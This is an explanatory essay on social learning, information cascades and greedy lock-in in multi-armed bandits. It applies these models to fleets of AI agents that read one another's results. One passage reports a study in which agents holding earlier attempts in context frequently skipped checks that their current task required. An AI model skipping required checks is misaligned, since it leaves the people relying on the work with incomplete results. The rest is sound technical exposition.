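# Do networked learners that copy their neighbours explore too little, and what does that predict for fleets of AI agents?

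## What does it mean to learn from neighbours, and what counts as exploring too little?

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define social learning roughly as revising beliefs based on what other people do, what results from it, and what they say about it. People and animals do this a lot, usually with good reason, since others often know something useful. But it can also lead to bad decisions. The paper mentions transplant patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

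Economists have built formal models of such episodes since the early 1990s. Computer scientists and statisticians have studied the related problem of how a single decision-maker should divide its time between testing options and using the best one found so far. Both bodies of work are relevant to groups of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running code and using other software. Developers now run many agents at once, often as copies of one model, and let them read one another's results. If each agent adopts whatever seems to have worked for the others, the group may settle on an inferior method because no agent keeps testing the alternatives.

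### One learner, two options

The standard model of choice under this kind of uncertainty is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, which were once nicknamed one-armed bandits. In each round, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the reward from the arm it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists many cases that fit, including a doctor choosing a drug, a news site choosing a headline and a shop setting a price. Medical trials were the original motivation, because a trial has to find out which treatment works while harming as few patients as possible.

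Suppose a gambler can play two machines. Machine A pays one coin on 50% of pulls and machine B on 60%, but the gambler doesn't know which is better. The gambler explores by pulling the machine that looks worse so far to learn more about it. Pulling the one that looks better is called exploitation, and a greedy learner does this every time.

Suppose the gambler tries each machine once, and A pays while B does not. The averages so far are 1 for A and 0 for B, so a greedy gambler returns to A. Later losses will drag A's average down towards one half, but never to zero, and B therefore never gets a second pull. This piece of bad luck has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or one in five. (More starting data makes the trap less likely without removing it.)

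Regret measures what such mistakes cost. It is the reward that the best arm would have brought over *T* rounds, minus the reward the learner can expect to collect:

$$R(T) = T\cdot\max(\mu_A,\mu_B) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here μ is an arm's average reward and *r* is the reward received in round *t*. Machine B would pay about 600 coins over 1,000 pulls, while a gambler stuck on A collects about 500, losing about 100 coins every 1,000 pulls. Since at least one greedy gambler in five gets stuck on A, the regret of greedy play grows in proportion to time, by at least about 20 coins per 1,000 pulls on average.

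A better learner also loses something, because it can only find out that a machine is worse by pulling it. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2024) describes a simple method that loses about as little as any method can. The learner pulls the two machines at random and keeps a confidence interval for each, a range around the observed average that very probably contains the true one. After *n* pulls the range extends about √(2 log *T* / *n*) to either side. Once the two ranges no longer overlap, the learner permanently commits to the better machine. If the true averages differ by Δ, separating them takes on the order of log *T* / Δ² pulls, so halving the difference quadruples the pulls needed. Total regret grows only like log *T* / Δ, and no method that does tolerably well across all cases can beat logarithmic growth in the long run. Some regret is therefore normal, but regret that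 never levels off is the sign of a bad learner.

### Too little, compared with what?

The natural benchmark for a group is an imaginary planner who chooses every member's arm to maximize the group's total reward. A group under-explores when it explores less than this planner would choose.

An example from Slivkins, with numbers added, shows how the gap arises. A hundred people choose in turn between two options, and each posts the result for everyone after. Each option always pays the same amount, so one try reveals its value. People expect option 1 to pay 0.6 and option 2 to pay 0.5, with option 2's true value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The first person takes option 1 and receives 0.55. That is still more than the 0.5 they expect from option 2, so everyone else takes option 1 too. Nobody ever tries option 2, though it has a 45% chance of being better.

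The planner would send the second person to option 2. That person loses 0.05 on average. Each of the 98 later people gains about 0.10 on average, since they switch only if option 2 turns out to be better. The group gains nearly ten units overall, but the person who tried option 2 gets none of that gain.

Slivkins gives two reasons why real people explore less than the planner would. They tend to be short-sighted, and even those who look ahead would rather let somebody else do the testing. An option that looks poor on little evidence "may remain unexplored forever". This is lock-in, a group's lasting commitment to one option after it has stopped gathering evidence on the others.

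Lock-in can be sensible. The planner also stops testing, as does the gambler whose two confidence intervals have separated. More exploration can be worthwhile when more people have yet to choose, so no fixed amount counts as enough. If the second person in the example had also been the last, the planner would have chosen option 1 too, because nobody would have been left to use the information.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a group has chosen well. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare two versions of one model. In the first, people see all the private evidence of those who chose before them, and they all end up making the right choice. In the second, they see only the earlier choices, and they still end up agreeing, but often on the wrong option. An observer who saw only the final choices could not tell the two groups apart.

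The same difficulty arises with AI agents' choice of code libraries, which are ready-made components for building software. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents writing TypeScript mostly import the popular React family of components, and that agents' choices generally follow the norms of each language. Import counts can't show whether agents choose React because it is the best option for most of that work, which it may well be, or because so much existing code already uses it. To show under-exploration, a researcher needs to know how well the neglected options would have performed, or at least needs a comparison group of similar learners who cannot see one another.

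### What a learner can see of a neighbour

A neighbour, in this literature, is anyone whose behaviour a learner can observe, whether or not they live nearby. How much the learner can observe matters a great deal. Sometimes it is the choice alone: Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, give the example of consumers, who see what others buy but not how much they enjoy it. Sometimes it is the choice and its result, as with a restaurant review. Sometimes neighbours also pass on their reasons and the evidence behind them. (There are odd cases too. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that firms may see each other's profits without seeing the techniques that produced them.)

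These differences help to separate three ways a group can fail. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own evidence and follows earlier choices, so later choices reveal nothing new. In greedy lock-in, all results are public, but everyone picks whatever looks best so far. In free-riding, people understand the value of a test but leave it to others, because they can see the result without running the test themselves. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) make similar distinctions between the research traditions that study each failure.

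| Failure | What learners see of one another | Why learning stops | Would showing more cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Choices only | Evidence exists, but imitation keeps it hidden | Yes, if people can see the private evidence |
| Greedy lock-in | Choices and results | Nobody produces new evidence on the option that looks worse | No, the missing results do not exist |
| Free-riding | Choices and results | Each waits for someone else to produce the evidence | No, visible results are the reason for waiting |

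The loss in a cascade comes from blocked information rather than, strictly speaking, from too little exploration. Banihashem and colleagues point out that a planner who could read everyone's private evidence in the cascade model would not need to explore at all, only to pick the best option based on what the group already knows. Cascades still belong in this discussion because they look just like the other two problems from outside but need a very different remedy.

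Greedy lock-in and free-riding are harder to tell apart, since in both cases results are public and few people test anything. The difference shows when the learner is alone. In the models that Hörner and Skrzypacz survey, a lone player will try a risky option even at a small expected loss, because what it learns will be useful later. When others are already experimenting, the same player sometimes stops and watches. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, attribute this to information being a public good, though they also find that the prospect of others' future tests encourages a player to experiment now. A greedy learner applies the same rule whether or not it has neighbours. Testing identical learners with and without neighbours can therefore help distinguish the two, which is one reason for a study of AI agents to include a condition without neighbours. In practice,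 a group might well have both problems.

### A fleet of agents in the same terms

A fleet is many AI agents deployed at once, often running on the same model. Its arms are the options the agents repeatedly choose between, such as methods, tools, code libraries or lines of research. Agents usually learn from one another through a shared record, such as a forum, a common memory, a store of code or a running count of what others picked, rather than by meeting as people do.

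In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) build a fleet that fits the bandit model almost exactly. The arms include "skill files", written procedures that an agent reads before attempting a task. An agent can look at the skill a peer used in the previous round and the reward it earned. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one research problem, fits the model less neatly. The arms were research directions. The copies posted findings to a shared forum, uploaded code to a common store, and could have any idea scored by a remote server. Each copy could therefore see the others' results and some of their reasoning.

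Most software projects offer much less than that, because a code repository shows what earlier programmers chose but seldom why. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested how much existing code influences coding agents. They used pairs of implementations that passed the same tests, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples in the repository, all four models preferred the same implementation in each of six pairs. When all the existing code used the other implementation, the agents dropped their preference in 359 of 360 trials.

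That number partly measures obedience, because the instructions told the agents to follow existing conventions. Both versions also worked equally well, so there was no better option to miss. Still, the result shows that a record of bare choices can override a default that all the models share. When the files closest to the new code used a different convention from those for a parallel feature, the agents nearly always followed the closest files, so being able to read a file does not make its author an influential neighbour.

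Fleets also learn on two timescales, which makes the comparison with people looser. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets; its context is the text it can read while it works. An agent can learn through context with its weights frozen, and can use what it learned on the next task. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured this with a small model on 109 tasks. Keeping earlier attempts in context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and training the weights as well brought it to 51.6%. The agents with earlier attempts in context looked things up less often and frequently skipped checks that the current task required, so stored experience can displace exploration that is still needed.

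Context usually belongs to one agent, but agents can share a memory stored outside the model. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights built up a store of outcomes and corrections, and the store remained useful when the researchers gave it to a different model. Lessons stored this way last beyond the task and can spread between agents without retraining.

The slower timescale is that of the central update, a change to the model or its standing instructions that reaches every agent in the fleet. These updates can still be frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions to the version in service. The developers pool those reactions into reward signals, adjust the weights, test the new version and release it, as often as every five hours.

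An update is central mainly because it reaches the whole fleet, rather than because of how it is made. Mirtaheri and colleagues changed weights for a single deployment and left the base model alone, which is local learning. A developer who rewrites one line of the instructions given to every agent makes a central update without changing any weights. That developer is also much closer to the imaginary planner than anyone in a human crowd is. The website operator in Slivkins's model can recommend that a customer try the neglected option but cannot require it, whereas a developer can instruct one copy in ten to try it.

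## Why can a group that sees only choices stop learning?

Two papers from 1992 show how people who reason correctly can copy one another into a mistake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Before anyone sees any evidence, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else can see and that may be wrong. All the signals are equally reliable. Suppose 99 signals point to B, but the person whose signal points to A chooses first.

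That person goes to A. The second person can work out what the first signal was. It cancels their own, so they fall back on the prior odds and also go to A. They would have gone to A whatever their own signal was, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and faces the same decision. Everyone ends up at A, although 99 signals out of 100 pointed to B. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls this a herd externality, because joining the herd is the best choice for the second person but harms those who choose later.

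Banerjee's formal model has many more options. They are the points on a line, and only one of them pays. Each person has a signal with probability α, a signal is right with probability β, and a wrong signal is just a random point. People with signals follow them until somebody without a signal copies a predecessor. One option then has two backers, which outweighs any single signal, so later people join it unless their own signal matches an option that somebody has already picked. The right option therefore stays undiscovered if everyone who picked before the first copier was wrong. In a large group, this has probability

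$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

If half the people have signals and half the signals are right, there is a one in three chance that nobody picks the right option, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. If the same people had chosen without looking at one another, about a quarter would have picked the right option.

### A cascade, step by step

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) use a simpler set-up in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People in a queue decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and each sees all earlier decisions but none of the earlier signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

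Suppose the thing is good. The first person follows their signal. The second person follows their own signal if it agrees with the first person's decision, and otherwise tosses a coin.

| First two decisions | Probability | What the third person does |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595 | Adopts, whatever their signal |
| Both reject | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195 | Rejects, whatever their signal |
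| One of each | 0.21 | Follows their own signal |

After two adoptions, the third person puts the chance that the thing is good at about 75%. (The coin toss lowers this estimate, because the second adopter may have had a bad signal and tossed heads.) A bad signal of their own would lower it only to 57%, so they would still adopt. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted either way, so their estimate is also 75% before they consider their own signal, and the same is true for everyone after them, even the millionth person.

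If the first two people disagree, their signals must have been opposite, and the third person starts afresh. Each further pair has only a 21% chance of not starting a cascade, so after ten people a cascade has begun in all but about one group in 2,500. Dividing the first pair's chances of starting a right or wrong cascade by 0.79, the chance that a pair starts either, gives the final split: about 75% of groups lock into the right choice and 25% into the wrong one.

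The order of the signals can determine whether everyone adopts or rejects. Everyone adopts if two good signals come before two bad ones, but rejects if the two bad ones come first.

A person who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the whole queue adds only about five percentage points. If 101 people instead put their signals on a public list and followed the majority, they would choose wrongly about 13 times in a million. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues compares the two arrangements and finds that, however accurate the signals are, a queue that sees only decisions gets less than half of the possible improvement. With signals that are right 70% of the time, it gets under a fifth.

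All 101 signals exist in both arrangements and cost nobody anything, so what the queue suffers from is lost information rather than under-exploration proper.

### What breaks a cascade

Because the shared belief stops at 75%, a cascade is as easy to break after a million people as after three. One contrary public report, as reliable as a single private signal, lowers that belief to 57%. If the next person's own signal is bad, their belief drops to 36% and they reject. If it is good, they adopt, so others can learn from decisions again. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) calculated how much public reports help when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without reports, 81% of groups are in the right cascade by the thousandth person. This rises to 86% with an average of one report per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten.

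A public report released before anyone has chosen can make the group less accurate. If the report is right 71% of the time and private signals are right 70% of the time, the first person follows the report and so does everyone else. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without the report. A slightly better-informed person who chooses first has the same effect. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority, according to the Talmud.

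Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. In the model with many options, two people who choose separately can pick the same option only if both are right. Suppose 20 people choose in isolation, each with a 50% chance of having a signal, and each signal has a 50% chance of being right. The chance that at least two of them find the right option is about 98%. Everyone after them can then see the match and follow it, but the first 20 have to choose without help from others.

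A cascade also can't form if a strong enough private signal is always possible. Economists call signals bounded if there is a limit to how confident one signal can make a person, and unbounded if there is no limit. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that a group of this kind is sure to learn the truth eventually if and only if signals are unbounded, a result Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the survey.

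Evidence adds up when it is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If *R* is the evidence from earlier decisions and *r* is the evidence from a person's private signal, that person adopts when *R* + *r* is above zero. A signal that is right 70% of the time is worth at most ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in either direction. Two adoptions are worth 1.12, so no private signal can outweigh them. If signals are unbounded, *r* always has some chance of being large enough to reverse the decision. Each decision therefore carries some information, and the group can't stay unsure forever if the decisions continue without end.

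Even with unbounded signals, a group may learn very slowly. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) studies how many people choose wrongly before the group settles. That number is always finite, but its average is infinite if very strong signals are too rare, because very long wrong herds happen often enough to dominate the average. The average is infinite even when private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For a broad class of signals, a planner with a finite budget cannot fix this by controlling what people see and offering subsidies. Precise information about others makes people ignore their own signals, while vague information causes more mistakes. A planner who could dictate how people weigh their evidence would succeed.

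(In practice it is hard to know which case applies. As the survey points out, no data could distinguish signals that are very strong but extremely rare from signals that never occur.)

Finer choices help because someone who can name any degree of confidence reveals their signal, whereas "adopt" or "reject" hides it. But adding one option can make things worse. In an example from the survey, people choose a number between 0 and 1, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the error. If they can choose only 0 or 1 and signals are right 70% of the time, the first person follows their signal and has an expected penalty of 0.3. If ½ is also available, choosing it lowers the penalty to 0.25, whatever their signal. Everyone therefore chooses ½, and nobody learns anything. With five options, the first person chooses 0.75 if their signal favours 1 and 0.25 if it favours 0, so their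 choice reveals their signal again. The typical final error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. Weak signals need a far finer scale. When signals are right 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

Herds form in Banerjee's model even though people can choose any point on a line. A near miss earns nothing, so nobody gains by moving their choice slightly towards their own signal.

### Learning from neighbours again and again

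Everyone in these queues chooses once, on a single signal. Firms, friends and AI agents often choose repeatedly and keep receiving new evidence. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) models such a group. In every period, each member gets a new private signal, sees what their neighbours chose in earlier periods, and chooses again. Everyone is connected to everyone else through some chain of observation. A member's own signals would eventually correct a wrong choice, so the question is how quickly that happens.

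The paper measures learning speed by a rate *r*, where the chance of a mistake after *t* periods shrinks roughly like e^(−rt). If signals are right 90% of the time, a person learning alone has a rate of about 0.51. A group of *n* people who share all their signals learns *n* times as fast, because each member sees *n* signals per period. But if they see only one another's choices, their rate cannot exceed about 4.4, whatever the group's size. This limit is twice the log-odds of the strongest possible signal. A thousand people who watch their neighbours therefore learn no faster than ten people who pool their signals, and at least 99% of the information in the thousand people's signals is lost.

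Huang and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If members learned faster than the limit, their choices would soon be better evidence than anything a member could have gathered privately, and everyone would rationally stop using their own signals. But choices that no longer depend on signals add no new evidence, so the evidence in them could not have kept growing that fast. No member of a connected group can escape the limit by learning faster than the rest, because a member can always do about as well as a neighbour by copying them.

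In this model too, members get evidence without having to try an option. By assumption, they never see the rewards of their choices, so they have no reason to test an option to learn about it.

The limit applies to the long run, and the proof assumes bounded signals. Huang and colleagues also calculated results for the first ten periods for short-sighted people standing in a line, each watching the person on either side. In every period, these people did worse than five people who shared their signals. Nobody has yet shown that rational members of such networks learn any faster than they would alone.

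Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, found a similar limit even when a planner writes everyone's strategy, so self-interest alone doesn't explain it. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the slowest member of any network learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. Each choice has to be right and also reveal the member's signal to others. To be right nearly all the time, a member must go along with neighbours who agree, even against their own signals. If everyone does that, the whole group may settle on the wrong choice for good. Members who defer less reveal more about their signals, but they also make more mistakes.

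A planner can get close to this limit in a large group. Where everyone can see everyone, the planner can have members follow their own signals when these are decisive and otherwise copy the previous period's majority. In Brandl's example, everyone then learns nearly four times as fast as a person learning alone. Self-interested people wouldn't keep to this rule, since any one of them would do better by always copying the majority.

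There are two ways past the limit. First, an observer who watches everyone, and whom nobody watches, can learn faster as the group grows, because the observer's choices don't influence the evidence. Second, members can see their neighbours' signals as well as their choices, in which case Brandl finds that the limit rises in proportion to the size of the largest neighbourhood. Groups that share their reasons and data could therefore learn much faster than groups that share only decisions.

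### How people handle one another's choices

People in laboratory experiments don't behave quite as the models assume. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes a review by Weizsäcker (2010), which found that people follow their own signals so often that it lowers their earnings. Later work found a smaller bias, and one experiment found it only where a person's signal conflicted with what others had done. The bias hurts the individual but helps those who come later, because the individual's choices continue to reveal private evidence.

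People also make a mistake that hurts the group's learning. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) recruited 1,040 people online and arranged them in sequences of 40. Each person guessed which of two states was true, using a private signal and some of the earlier guesses. The chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess was 25% in 130 sparse networks and 75% in 130 dense ones. Participants were paid for correct guesses and got no feedback until the end.

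Someone using only their own signal could be right 69.15% of the time. The last eight people in each sequence beat this by 8.73 percentage points on sparse networks, but by 4.12 points on dense ones. If density made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time. Dense networks did slightly better early in the sequence, and the two types were about equally accurate across all 40 positions.

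The last eight went against their own signals almost equally often on sparse networks (138 times) and dense ones (136 times). When they did, they were right 82% of the time on sparse networks but 71% on dense ones, so others were a less reliable guide on dense networks.

Rational people should not have this problem. Dasaratha and He calculate that rational guessers in the last eight places on the dense networks would have been right at least 96.8% of the time. The likely explanation is correlation neglect, in which people treat their neighbours' choices as independent evidence and forget that the neighbours have been watching one another.

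An earlier theoretical paper, Dasaratha and He (2017), *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, shows how quickly this error builds up. Suppose everyone sees all their predecessors, and each person announces an exact degree of belief. The second person combines the first person's evidence with their own. The third treats both announcements as independent, so they count the first person's evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. If the first few people had misleading signals, the group can become almost certain of something false. Sparse networks do better in this model because they have fewer paths along which evidence gets counted again.

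Finer choices would have kept a rational group learning, because its members could subtract the information those choices share and recover every signal. They don't protect people who neglect correlation, because those people don't know the choices share information. People are prone to the same error when they see a running count of what others picked, since the count doesn't show which picks were copies.

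The experiment's other evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Each misleading signal among the first eight people lowered the accuracy of the last eight by an extra 2.5 percentage points on dense networks, though that estimate could well be due to chance. The follow-up in the 2019 paper tests the explanation more directly. The first 32 people in each sequence saw nobody else's guesses, so their errors were independent. Later participants who saw about a quarter of those guesses were right 68.2% of the time, and those who saw about three quarters were right 72.5% of the time. Seeing more guesses therefore helped when the people guessing had not copied each other. Accuracy was low overall, probably because the first 32 guessed carelessly. They followed their own signals only 82% of the time, compared with 94% for the people who went first in the main experiment.

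## Can a group that also sees results still settle on the worse option?

Information cascades form because people can't see one another's evidence. Making everyone's results public removes that problem, but the group can still settle on the worse option. Like the unlucky gambler, a group can get bad results from the better machine and never go back to it.

Suppose the same two machines pay on 60% and 50% of pulls, and somebody has tried each once. People then arrive one at a time, see all earlier results, and pick the machine with the higher average. The one-in-five bad start that kept the gambler on the worse machine now keeps everyone on it. A million people do no better here than one gambler, because they all apply the same rule to the same record.

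### More data makes the trap rarer but doesn't remove it

Starting with more trials makes it less likely that the better arm has failed every time. After ten trials of each arm, this happens in only about one case in 9,500. Researchers had known for decades that greedy learning fails in simple cases like the first one, but they had no general result for learners who start with a reasonable amount of data until Banihashem and colleagues proved one in 2023.

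A group can get stuck without such extreme luck. There is a 17% chance that the better arm pays on four or fewer of its ten trials. Its average is then at most 0.4, and it stays there until somebody tries the arm again. The worse arm's average fluctuates before settling near 0.5. There is about a 48% chance that it never falls as low as 0.4, in which case nobody goes back to the better arm. Multiplying the two probabilities gives at least an 8% chance of lock-in, roughly 750 times the chance of ten failures in a row.

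The general proof combines the same two events. In the first, the better arm's starting average falls well below the worse arm's true average, which takes only ordinary bad luck. In the second, the worse arm's average stays above some threshold between those two values. This is harder to prove because it has to hold forever. Banihashem and colleagues turn the worse arm's running total into a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one. A positive martingale is unlikely ever to grow very large, so the average has a real chance of never falling below the threshold. That chance is at least proportional to the distance between the threshold and the arm's true average. The two events involve different arms, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

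For greedy learners who start with *N*₀ trials of each arm, the result is

$$\Pr[\text{nobody ever picks the better arm}] \;\ge\; \frac{c_1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-c_2 N_0 \Delta^2}$$

Δ is the difference between the arms' true averages, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that don't depend on how many people come later. The proof assumes that neither arm succeeds almost always or almost never. If Δ is smaller than about 1/√*N*₀, the second factor hardly matters, so quadrupling the starting data only halves the guaranteed chance of failure, whereas each extra trial multiplies the chance of an unbroken run of failures by 0.4. Far more data than 1/Δ² would make lock-in unlikely, but that much data would also nearly settle which arm is better. When Δ is 0.1, 1/Δ² is 100 trials of each arm.

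Since the probability of failure doesn't shrink as more people arrive, regret grows in proportion to their number. With ten starting trials, the group in the example loses at least eight coins on average for every 1,000 people. The theorem also applies to a single greedy learner, such as a developer who always releases the version that has scored best so far.

People who start with correct beliefs and reason perfectly from the evidence can get stuck on one option too. Suppose they expect arm 1 to pay 0.1 more than arm 2, and each arm's average payoff lies between 0 and 1. Banihashem and colleagues show that there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries arm 2. The proof uses the group's estimate of arm 1's advantage, which starts at 0.1. New evidence can raise or lower a rational estimate, but the expected change is zero, so the average estimate over all possible histories remains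 0.1. People try arm 2 only when the estimate has fallen to zero or below, and the estimate can never exceed 1. For the average to be 0.1, there must therefore be at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries arm 2.

Skipping arm 2 does no harm when arm 1 is better. But if arm 2 has some chance of being much better however good arm 1 is, the group's average regret again grows in proportion to time.

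### Optimists, pessimists and UCB1

Few people take averages entirely at face value. In the main model of Banihashem and colleagues, a person can value an arm at any number within √(η/*n*) of its observed average, where *n* is the number of times the arm has been tried and η (eta) sets how far people may stray from the data. If η is 2 and an arm has been tried 100 times, the range extends about 0.14 on either side of the observed average and contains the true average at least 96% of the time.

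An optimist values each arm at the top of its range and a pessimist at the bottom. The model also covers people who give more weight to recent results, who choose partly at random, or who like one arm better than the evidence justifies. Different people may behave differently. (Whether language-model agents fall anywhere in this range is an empirical question, which researchers test by giving them bandit problems.)

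If everyone stays within these ranges, the amount of starting data is fixed and the arms are close together, the probability of lock-in is at least e^(−O(η)), where O(η) means at most some constant times η. Optimism therefore reduces the danger quickly, but no fixed amount removes it. The table shows why for ten starting trials of each arm. Each row gives the bonus an optimist adds to the better arm's average and the unlucky starts that can still leave that arm untried for good.

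| η | Bonus after ten trials | Successes in ten trials that can still trap the group | Probability of such a start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 4 or fewer | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 or fewer | 5.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 or fewer | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 or none | 0.2% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | None | 0.01% |

After such a start, the group gets stuck only if the worse arm's results also stay good enough. With a still larger bonus, the group would try the better arm again even after ten failures. But a few more failures would shrink the bonus, and the group could then get stuck.

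UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, avoids this by adding an optimism bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*) to each arm's average, where *t* is the current round and *n* is the number of times the arm has been tried. An arm with 100 trials has a bonus of 0.37 in round 1,000. If it is not tried again, its bonus reaches 0.53 by round one million. Because the bonus keeps growing, UCB1 eventually tries every neglected arm again. In the model's terms, η grows with log *T*, so the probability of lock-in falls roughly as 1/*T*. Regret then grows only like log *T* / Δ.

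Thompson sampling achieves a similar result through chance. It randomly draws a plausible average for each arm, given the evidence, and picks the arm with the highest draw, so each arm's chance of being picked equals the probability, on current evidence, that it is the best. If the draws must stay within a range set by a fixed η, Thompson sampling gets stuck too.

UCB1's advantage may take a long time to appear. With a difference of 0.1 between the arms, a standard guarantee limits UCB1's loss to about 80 ln *T* coins over *T* rounds. That limit is higher than the greedy group's minimum loss in the example for roughly the first 120,000 rounds. UCB1 usually does better than its guarantee, but over a short period greedy learning may well lose fewer coins.

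Pessimism doesn't help. If learners start with enough data for their level of caution, the guaranteed minimum probability of lock-in is about the same as for greedy learners, however cautious they are and however much their caution varies. Pessimists mark an arm down more when it has had fewer trials, so the neglected arm gets the larger penalty, while the popular arm's penalty shrinks with every new result.

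A few optimists can make up for many people who never explore. Suppose each person has a probability *q* of being an optimist, and everyone else behaves in any way the model allows. For a given difference between the arms, Banihashem and colleagues show that total regret is at most on the order of

$$T e^{-c\eta} + \frac{\eta}{q}$$

where *c* is a constant. The optimists keep trying the better arm until it has on the order of η/Δ² results. By then its record is so clear that even pessimists choose it. If only one person in 20 is an optimist, gathering those results takes about 20 times as long as it would if everyone were, but this delay happens only once.

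The first term still grows with *T*, so moderate optimists reduce the chance of permanent failure without eliminating it. Regret falls to the logarithmic rate only if the minority is as optimistic as UCB1. The minority can be small, as long as its share doesn't shrink as the group grows.

### When each person makes several choices

So far, each person has chosen once and left. Someone who will choose several times has a selfish reason to explore, since a good discovery will improve their later choices. If every newcomer explored even a little, their combined exploration might be enough for the whole group.

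*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that a group that sees all earlier results can still settle on the worse option, because its members usually explore too little. In the model, each person sees those results, makes *m* choices in a row and then leaves. One example is people who use an AI system and share their experiences. Somebody writing a CV might try several prompts and keep the best result, so only the highest reward counts. Somebody with a batch of similar tasks might care about the total, and somebody relying on a car's autopilot might care most about the worst outcome.

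The group can still get stuck in all these cases. For any fixed *m*, the probability that the better arm gets only a few tries is at least *q*^*m*, where *q* is a positive number that depends on people's initial beliefs. Average regret therefore grows in proportion to time. The main result assumes that each try has a small cost and that people can skip a turn.

Individuals' exploration doesn't add up across the group because each person tries an unpromising arm only if the result could change one of their own later choices. Suppose everyone has three choices and wants the highest total payoff. Arm 1 seems to pay about 0.6, and people initially think arm 2 is equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 1. If the first two tries of arm 2 fail, its estimated average falls to 0.25. Even two successes in a row would raise it only to 0.5, too low to change the person's last choice, so they don't try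 arm 2. The next person has the same record for arm 2 and the same number of choices, so they don't try it either. As long as arm 1's estimate stays above 0.5, nobody tries arm 2 again.

An arm that succeeds 70% of the time fails on both of its first two tries 9% of the time. If each person chose ten times, six early failures would be enough to make everyone stop choosing it, which has about a one in 1,400 chance of happening. Longer visits may therefore help a great deal in practice. The guaranteed minimum chance of failure also falls exponentially with *m*, but nobody yet knows how quickly the true chance falls.

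In some cases the group does find the better arm. If each arm always gives the same reward, and each person gets two tries and counts only the better result, the first person tries both arms and everyone then knows which is better. People can also explore by accident. Suppose tries carry no penalty, nobody can skip a turn, and only the best result counts. Someone who succeeds on the first try then has nothing to gain or lose from the rest. If people in that position choose at random, the neglected arm keeps getting tries and the group eventually learns which arm is better.

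### Neighbours and the royal family

These models assume that everyone sees every result. If people see only their neighbours' results, they may be less likely to all get discouraged at once. Bala and Goyal studied this case in *Learning from Neighbors* (1993; journal version 1998). In each period, everyone in their model chooses the arm that looks best for that period alone, sees the choices and results of a fixed set of neighbours, and updates their beliefs. They learn from their neighbours' results but infer nothing from the choices themselves.

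If chains of observation link everyone in the group, they all end up with the same long-run payoff. Anyone whose neighbour kept doing better would see this and switch, and the same reasoning applies along the whole chain. The published version, Bala and Goyal (1998), concludes from this that if the arms have different payoffs, everyone ends up choosing the same one.

The option a group settles on need not be the best one. In a finite group, there is always some chance that everyone has a long enough run of bad luck at the same time to give up on the better option. Bala and Goyal therefore study an infinitely large group, where this can't happen by chance alone. Even there, a few people whom everyone watches, whom Bala and Goyal call the royal family, can mislead the rest.

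In their example, people live along an endless line and choose between an old arm, which everyone knows pays half the time, and a new one. Suppose the new arm pays 60% of the time if it is good and 40% if it is bad. It is in fact good, and everyone starts out thinking the chance of that is between 50% and 69%, so they all try it. Each person sees their own result, those of the people on either side, and those of a royal family of five.

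There is a 1% chance that all five members of the royal family fail with the new arm in the first period. Everyone then sees five failures and at most three successes, even though infinitely many people tried the new arm and 60% of them succeeded. Two more failures than successes are enough to bring even the most hopeful person's belief that the new arm is better below 50%, so everyone switches to the old arm. Its results reveal nothing about the new arm, so nobody ever goes back.

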